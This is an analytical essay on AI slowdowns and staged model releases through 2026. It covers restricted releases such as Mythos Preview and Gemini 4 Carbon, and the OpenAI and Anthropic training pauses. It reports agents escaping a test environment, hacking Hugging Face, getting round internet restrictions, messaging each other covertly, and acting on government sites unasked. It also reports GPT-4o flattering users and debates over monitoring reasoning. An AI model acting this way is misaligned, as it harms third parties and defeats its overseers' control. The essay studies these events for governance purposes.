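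Both approaches need reliable records of what companies do with their computers. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could obey almost any rule on its monitored machines and break it on others. This applies to waiting periods too, because an auditor who sees only some of the machines cannot tell whether a new model is already doing research on the rest. He therefore wants companies to publish regular reports on their computing use, and outside auditors to check the reports, before anyone agrees on a particular limit.

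A company could also increase its safety research without delaying capabilities, by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates the effect with an economic model that limits how much service customers can lose and how long each capability can be delayed. In the model, moving customers' computing power to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the assumed risk at full speed. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point, though the limits on delay rule out the kind of long slowdown that Lifland has in mind. Larsen and Dean would instead give customers much of the computing power taken from research.

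### The lead over China

A domestic slowdown can last only until a foreign developer reaches the same dangerous capabilities. Lifland wanted a slowdown far longer than the US lead over China, which he thought would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

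An American slowdown might also slow China. Lifland and colleagues noted that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from through distillation, and less valuable methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, a country can use computing power to run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the rest of the economy. The United States could therefore slow down and still expect to stay ahead.

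If US companies put 15 percent of their computing power into capability research and Chinese companies put in 64 percent, the United States would still have about twice as much for that research as China (1.35 against 0.64, taking total US computing power as 9 and China's as 1). Parrack also considers a case in which China pools its computing power and the United States cannot. If four US companies divided the 1.35 equally, each would have about 0.34, a little over half as much as a single Chinese project. The overall US advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed.

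Even if Parrack is right, a large lead in computing power mainly protects the United States from being overtaken. Chinese developers could still eventually build a dangerous system, possibly before anyone has learned how to align one.

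## The record of restricted and rushed releases

Developers have announced several times since 2019 that they were holding a model back. These cases help show whether a company would keep a finished model from its customers at all, something a forecast of how much time a delay would gain can't tell us. The table covers four of them, with rivals' releases counted up to the date each model was released more widely.

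| Model | Date | First users | Stated reason | Time to wider release | What rivals had released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | The public, but only for the smallest of four sizes | Malicious use | Nine months for the largest size | Larger language models |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | Outside testers, then users of Microsoft's Bing | Safety testing and alignment training | Seven months | Anthropic's first Claude, on the same day |
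| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 7, 2026 | About 50 organizations that build or maintain important software | No adequate safeguards against misuse in hacking | 63 days, as Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, with comparable hacking ability |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 28, 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | Feedback and better safeguards | 13 days | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, within two points on a general index |

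The waits got shorter each time, but four hand-picked cases don't establish a trend. GPT-4's wait is also measured from the end of training, while the others are measured from the public announcement, by which time the company had already had the model for a while.

Developers' stated reasons for restricting releases are mostly about how people might misuse the model. Limiting access to trusted users helps against hackers and propagandists, but a model with goals of its own could still pursue them on a trusted user's network. So these cases are fairly good evidence of whether developers will accept a delay when they see a danger, but much weaker evidence of what they would do about misalignment.

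### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing capability. In February 2019 it published a version with 124 million parameters (weights) and withheld the larger ones because of "concerns about malicious applications", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. In August, OpenAI said it might still change its plan for the largest version if a research partner found something worrying or people misused the 774-million-parameter version. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on November 5.

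By then the delay no longer kept much from anyone. VentureBeat reported in August that OpenAI had spoken with five organizations that had replicated the full model. Other developers released larger models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The release showed that a developer can stick to an announced plan after rivals have overtaken it, though OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and so had little revenue to lose by waiting.

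OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, after what the company described as more than six months of work to make it safer and better aligned. In the meantime, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. Further training during those months also made GPT-4 more useful, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was ordinary product development. OpenAI's partner Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI's own release.

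### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected marketing, and InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which people compared the announcement to GPT-2's.

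Access went through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

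The head start over other developers was short. By April 30, 23 days after the announcement, anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Willison noted that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5's hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos. More detailed results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put Mythos somewhat ahead. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

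That newer version was still called Mythos Preview. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without a new release, which complicates staged deployment. If a company approves a stage based on one version and then keeps improving the model, users may get abilities that the company didn't consider when it approved the stage.

Anthropic kept Mythos restricted for another 40 days after GPT-5.5 became available, so a rival's release did not immediately end its restraint. On May 22, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which stayed restricted. If a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help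 with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The safeguards may have been nearly finished on May 22, or Anthropic may have settled for less than it had planned. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that the company had tested Fable 5 internally and had outsiders attack it, and that the filters were deliberately cautious at first, so they would also catch some harmless requests. Either way, Fable 5 was staged by permissions, since the public got the model's general ability but not its most dangerous uses. The filters screen for dangerous requests from users, so they would do little about a model that misbehaved during a harmless task.

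### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview mainly to find security holes, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Some also fixed the bugs quickly. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 security holes in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

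Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible security holes and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were both real and serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious holes to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

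Anthropic expected many more patches, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a security hole becomes public. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data on security holes, so it has an interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's published figures.

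By the ledger's count, maintainers had fixed about 9 percent of the holes that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn (202 of 2,298). This is a fairer measure than the share of all findings fixed, 0.8 percent, which makes the effort look worse than it was because nobody had checked most of the findings. Maintainers also considered the holes less serious than Claude did. Of those both had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, and maintainers 51.3 percent.

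Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding security holes. The AISI results are evidence against the broadest version of that claim, though they also show that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos. His other complaint, that almost none of the holes had been patched, is better supported. When Fable 5 came out, most of the serious open-source holes that Anthropic had reported were probably still unpatched, and it had not yet reported hundreds of others.

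The restriction still helped, because companies that could repair their own software got a head start of several weeks. It did less for projects that depended on a few overworked volunteers. A longer restriction would have given these projects more time, but they also needed more people, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

By the autumn of 2026, giving cyber defenders a new model first had become fairly routine. In July, Google announced that it was limiting a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). When it introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, it again started with a small group of defenders, planning to collect feedback and improve the safeguards before a wider release (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*).

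The next users were to come from Google's Fairwind program, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, hospitals, banks and energy companies. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, applicants must go through a background check, let only their internal security teams use the model, and keep logs of its use. Google also cited its participation in the US government's voluntary testing of new models before release. It promised general release "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

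That turned out to be 13 days. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on November 10 that the model was open to developers, businesses and consumers. Thirteen days is long enough to fix a filter that blocks the wrong requests or to scan an important program for security holes. But Anthropic had reported that serious holes found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so a defender who found one on the first day might still have been working on the patch when attackers gained access to Carbon.

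In one reassuring result, serious misalignment alerts during coding work within Google fell by almost 80 percent compared with the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Cornelißen pointed out that nobody outside the program could check such figures while the model was restricted.

Google had little commercial reason to wait longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon ranked first on a general index of model ability with 59 points, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Still, Google briefly held back a model that was ahead of its rivals, which a company that cared only about sales would probably not have done.

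Argon had a longer private period. The security company Wiz was using it to find vulnerabilities by August 19, 55 days before its general release on October 13. But Google owns Wiz, so this use was closer to internal deployment than to restricted release.

### Releases in a hurry

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days, users reported that the chatbot insulted and threatened them in long conversations. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

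Microsoft's own testing had not prepared it for such long conversations. On February 17 it limited them to five questions each, which stopped most of the strange behavior, and then gradually relaxed the limit. The launch was hasty but also a kind of staged deployment, because Microsoft found the fault during a preview and responded by restricting the chatbot. Microsoft could do this because the fault was obvious and the chatbot could do little except talk.

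Pressure can also shorten the stages that the public doesn't see. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company now gave staff and outside groups days to evaluate its most powerful models, when it had previously given them months. Some testers had less than a week for its o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

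Automation speeds up known tests, but finding a new danger may still take weeks of experimenting. If the GPT-4 tester's account is typical, a one-week test would miss some of the abilities that matter most.

According to Bloomberg, Anthropic also had to deal with a safety concern raised a few days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due. The company released the model on February 24, 2025, without the stronger safeguards it reserved for more dangerous models. It wrote at the time that its next model might well need them, because of results from tests related to biological and other weapons, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. A few days is enough time to rerun a test but hardly enough to design a new one. The dates are consistent with a careful review that settled the concern, but also with a schedule that left no time for a longer review.

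### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much more eager to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a small case of misalignment, since OpenAI's specification for its models explicitly discourages such behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

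OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update then generally did well in automated tests of its behavior, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, giving the good test results more weight than a few people's impressions.

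The trial was a staged release in the ordinary sense, reaching a few users before many. It failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was much the same thing that had caused the problem. Larger samples help catch rare faults, and this fault was not rare, so a trial with a hundred times as many users would only have shown more precisely that people liked being flattered.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some used it for deeply personal advice, so even a few days of the flawed version could do harm.

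This is a fairly good example for supporters of gradual deployment. Real use revealed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could undo the release in a day. It then added tests for flattery, said it would treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even without clear measurements, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. But users could see this fault in their own conversations. A model that flattered them more subtly might have kept good ratings and stayed in service for months.

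The expert testers came closest to catching the problem in advance, but they had only vague doubts to set against precise, favorable numbers. A developer that stages its releases will probably face the same choice again, with more at stake. If it counted only measured results, it would go ahead with the release each time.

### The pace of releases

Companies now have much less time for each stage. On November 18, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That is about one model every 12 days, close to the 13 days that Carbon was restricted.

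Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on the same index and cost about 17 percent less per task. Google announced Neon and released it to paying subscribers on the same day, eight days after Carbon's general release. Google could reasonably argue that such a small improvement didn't need a new restricted stage. But if a developer considers each improvement too small to justify a delay, a series of them can add up to a large improvement without any delay.

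Rivals moved just as fast. Carbon was first on the index on October 28. Three weeks later, Neon scored higher than Carbon but placed only third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A company that held back its best model for three months, as a careful test might require, could expect several rivals to pass it.

Dangerous abilities are growing quickly too. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, task length would go through a little under half a doubling in the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If defenders needed a year to repair their systems, models could handle tasks almost six times as long by the time they finished (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

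Restricting a model can work only until open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with it. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, on average. A three-month lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended in July 2026, well before Garrity found most of the reported holes still unfixed. Epoch AI's estimate covers general ability, however, and the lag in hacking ability may be longer.

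A company that restricts its own model can therefore give defenders some weeks or months. But how long the danger stays contained depends on the next developer to reach the same level, which may have weaker safeguards or publish its weights.

### Why companies delay

A delayed release isn't always evidence of caution, because delays for safety and delays for performance can look the same from outside at first. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Two months later, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests because, Altman explained, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company released the model on August 5.

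Cost can also be a reason to restrict a release. Some early skeptics thought Mythos might be extremely expensive to run and not especially good at anything besides security. A company short of computing power might want to limit such a model to a few large customers regardless of safety, and could still honestly give safety as one of its reasons.

A delay is better evidence of caution if the model is already good enough to sell, the company names the danger and what would have to change before release, and it gives up something by waiting. The Mythos case fits fairly well. Anthropic described the model as its most capable yet, made general release depend on better safeguards, and kept to that after OpenAI had released a comparable model. The evidence from Carbon is weaker, mostly because Google gave up so little by waiting 13 days, and Behemoth's delay is no evidence of caution.

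The public record is also incomplete. Announcing a restriction can bring a company good publicity, so the cases that outsiders know about are probably not typical. A developer may have dropped a model after an alarming test, or spent an extra month on safety without telling anyone, and outsiders would see only a gap between two releases. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is on record only because the company announced it. Haste can also stay hidden. The public learned of OpenAI's shorter tests because people involved spoke to a newspaper. Embedded evaluators could count both kinds of case if companies let them observe release decisions, including decisions to cancel.

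## Training pauses and delays in 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers began to delay training as well as releases. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. These cases are better evidence about misalignment than the restricted releases, because OpenAI was reacting to what its own agents had done, not just to what customers might do with them.

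### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

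The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on four other services and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

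OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May, during the training of new research models, one of its teams had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. In early July, agent activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know how significant the earlier signs were.

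About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The case for small steps depends on minor failures giving developers a warning. Here, somebody saw a minor failure, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

The model most responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no outside users, so restricting outside access could not have prevented the attack. METR had warned in 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and this attack is a clear example.

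Staging inside a company can still help. OpenAI had recently given its staff limited access to another model, trained to work on tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) reports that this trial revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had paused and described the problem in detail, but he doubted that better controls would fix a model that gets around its instructions whenever doing so helps it finish a task.

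OpenAI also ran the hacking test without the safeguards that came out of this trial, deliberately leaving them off so that they would not interfere with its measurements. The company therefore wasn't applying what it had learned at one stage to an earlier and more dangerous one.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests, deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, ran their own investigation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

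### The August slowdown

Weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown security holes of every severity in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

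On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold with no end date.

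Much of OpenAI's work continued. Its policy team said the company had not paused "all research, training, or customer-facing products", and smaller training runs and tests went ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began keeping count in January 2025.

That figure counts experiments regardless of size, so it could rise if researchers replaced a few large runs with many small ones. Some of the experiments may also have been safety work, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved to more secure systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources toward safety. Even so, the slowdown seems to have restricted the largest training runs much more than it restricted research, and research makes the next large run more effective.

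OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing power supports about 83 percent (100/120) as much work as it would without monitoring, which is like losing almost nine weeks of work a year.

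The two-week pause cost less than ongoing monitoring and happened only once. A company that wants to appear careful may therefore find it cheaper to announce a pause than to keep paying for good monitoring. Outsiders can easily see a pause but would struggle to notice if a company gradually monitored less.

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In the two-developer game, a developer slows down unilaterally if it thinks haste is too dangerous regardless of what its rival does. It might also do so if the pause is too short to affect the race much. The August slowdown fits both explanations, and only a longer pause would help to tell them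 apart.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. ABC News reported that only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test onto the internet. In the other cases, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. Meta's model, which was still in development, got access because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

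The difference matters more for judging how well each company contained its models than for judging alignment. A model that breaks into someone else's system has misbehaved even if nobody blocked its internet access. Anthropic's incidents came partly from tendencies it had failed to train out of earlier models.

The public also learned about some incidents late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an OpenAI model using an outside wiki for communication between agents. OpenAI disclosed the incident weeks later because it had been occupied with the Hugging Face attack, and then began working on rules for disclosing misalignment. Late disclosure makes gradual deployment less valuable to the industry because other developers can't learn from failures they haven't heard about.

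### Astra's release

The slowdown did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it required. On September 4, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the model had been released. The report came four weeks after OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating and 17 days after it announced the slowdown.

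OpenAI could argue that this is how a safety framework should work. It found a dangerous ability, paused the work that lacked protection, added safeguards and then released the model. Four weeks is little time to test safeguards for a new level of danger, but OpenAI had been strengthening its security since July.

Critics were more worried that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Marcus (2026) made this complaint in *Pause OpenAI, now*, quoting Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who found that Astra could apparently solve hard competition math problems without writing out any reasoning, while earlier models could do this only for basic word problems. The podcaster Rob Wiblin accused OpenAI of giving up its one meaningful safety assurance to stay competitive.

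This criticism matters because much of the protection OpenAI gained from the slowdown was monitoring. The company spent the summer improving its monitors, then released a model that can do more of its thinking unseen, which leaves less written reasoning to monitor. The new system also examines a model's actions and internal activity, so it doesn't depend entirely on written reasoning.

### The September pause

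*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This shortage gave it a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown by its rivals.

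OpenAI paused again two weeks later, without such an agreement. On September 20, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and used an outside chatbot service. According to OpenAI's technical account, as reported by the Chinese journalist 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, people began reviewing it three minutes later, and they ended the training run after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

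Detection had improved much since the summer, when about eight weeks passed between the first sign and an effective response. The improvement must have come partly from the August slowdown, during which OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools. This is the best evidence in these cases that a developer can use a pause to become safer.

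Stopping the agent took much longer than noticing it. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The September run continued for two and a half hours, about five times as long. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the company's kill switch failed. The delay did little harm with an agent that had reached a chatbot, but the Hugging Face agents had already shown that a group of agents could do far more once on the internet.

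OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. The first news reports connected it with unexpected behavior by OpenAI's agents on US government websites during the summer, because the company had disclosed that behavior a few hours earlier. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). None of these incidents appeared to involve nonpublic information. OpenAI's incident report, however, linked the pause to the escape on September 20, five days before the announcement.

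The pause was broader than the one in August. It covered training, testing and internal use with tools of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected that it would need to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI resumed the training on October 1, six days after the announcement, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. According to the same report, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity connected with its agents. Together, the August and September pauses stopped some of the company's most advanced training for about 20 days, not counting the large run it had put on hold in August.

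On October 23, OpenAI published a full account of the new protections in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had cut frontier training off from the internet and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, which exposed further weaknesses. That same week, three weeks after training had restarted, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

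These repairs mainly improved containment. They made it harder for a misbehaving agent to get out but did not make agents less inclined to try. OpenAI was also changing its alignment training, but the changes it made before September had not prevented the agent's escape. If alignment stays hard, the company will have to strengthen its barriers for each more capable model, and it will rely increasingly on AI to find the weak points.

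Offline training may also make the next stage riskier. A model trained without access to the real internet will first get it after training, perhaps when the company starts using the model for its own work. Developers would then know less about how it behaves online. OpenAI was probably right to accept this risk for models that had repeatedly abused their access, but it will need a carefully controlled stage of internet access before ordinary use.

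### Releases during and after the pause

OpenAI also canceled the release of Astra 6.1, a new version of its model. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported the decision the day before the company's annual developer conference. Canceling a release just before such an event is a visible sacrifice and good evidence that safety concerns could affect OpenAI's commercial plans. The sacrifice was temporary, however, because a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by mid-November.

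OpenAI released Astra, a model rated Critical for hacking, three weeks before the September pause. It announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized version with the same rating, in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5, five weeks after training resumed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, had reported on September 24 that the company planned to launch it at the conference. Neither model fits the claim in some reports that OpenAI released a model with this rating only days after announcing the pause.

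The claim may come from confusing the two pauses, since OpenAI did release Astra soon after announcing the August slowdown. It may also come from the earlier plan for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave that model to only a small number of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux security holes into working attacks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model it considered especially dangerous, though the company restricted access to it.

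OpenAI had little reason to expect its rivals to match its restraint. Nolan reported that Anthropic had paused some of its own training after hacks by rogue agents, but Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public 12 days after OpenAI's restart and three more models by November 18. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so companies could not count on the government to slow their competitors.

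The pauses may have lost OpenAI the lead for a time, but it remained near the front, and in mid-November its GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of Google's newest model. This is encouraging evidence that a company can survive pauses of a week or two. It is much weaker evidence that a company could survive a pause of a year, by which time a rival might be several generations ahead.

### Anthropic's measures of November 30

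On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow more time for improving security and alignment. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

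By the time of the decision, Anthropic had been dealing with hacks by its own models since the summer. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI. But Amodei was responding to a general danger, whereas OpenAI had paused because particular agents had just escaped. Amodei's decision therefore gives more support than OpenAI's to the hope that belief in danger will change what developers do.

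Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It slowed internal deployment and moved staff to safety work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier".

These measures cover more of a model's development and deployment than the others in this period. The delay applies before training, the waiting period and slower internal deployment apply afterward, and the pause on releases applies last. A company that restricted only its customers would not affect the first two stages, where OpenAI's agents had caused trouble.

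Each measure also lets capability research continue, which is why Lifland expected postponing the run to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether a model advances the frontier, and several small improvements might each not count as an advance.

Amodei considered six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap between two US companies is three months, six weeks is about half of it. If research continues at almost full speed, the company loses less ground to competitors, but it also gains less safety because dangerous capabilities are delayed less. The six weeks could still be valuable for security work, since it is much easier to secure a model's weights before anyone has had a chance to steal them, and Anthropic can finish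 that work before the new model exists.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have liked that the company sounded cautious while expecting little effect on sales. One day's trading also can't show how they would react to a delay that made the company lose its lead. But the rise is some evidence that shareholders would not immediately force a listed company to abandon a short delay.

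OpenAI responded the same day with its proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It supported restraint in principle and asked the industry to agree on shared rules, but did not match Anthropic's six-week delay. Lotz noted that both companies had acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Each had now accepted some of that disadvantage alone, at different times and for different reasons, so neither could be sure that its rival was slowing down too.

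Amodei presented most of Anthropic's measures as experiments, first steps that the company hoped to "formalize over time". Trying out a rule before making it permanent makes sense when nobody has used one like it. A 14-day wait might be too short to find anything, or it might accidentally block useful safety research. But an experimental rule is also easy to drop, and a company will be most tempted to drop it when a rival pulls ahead.

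He wanted to slow down rather than stop, which he thought was neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop".

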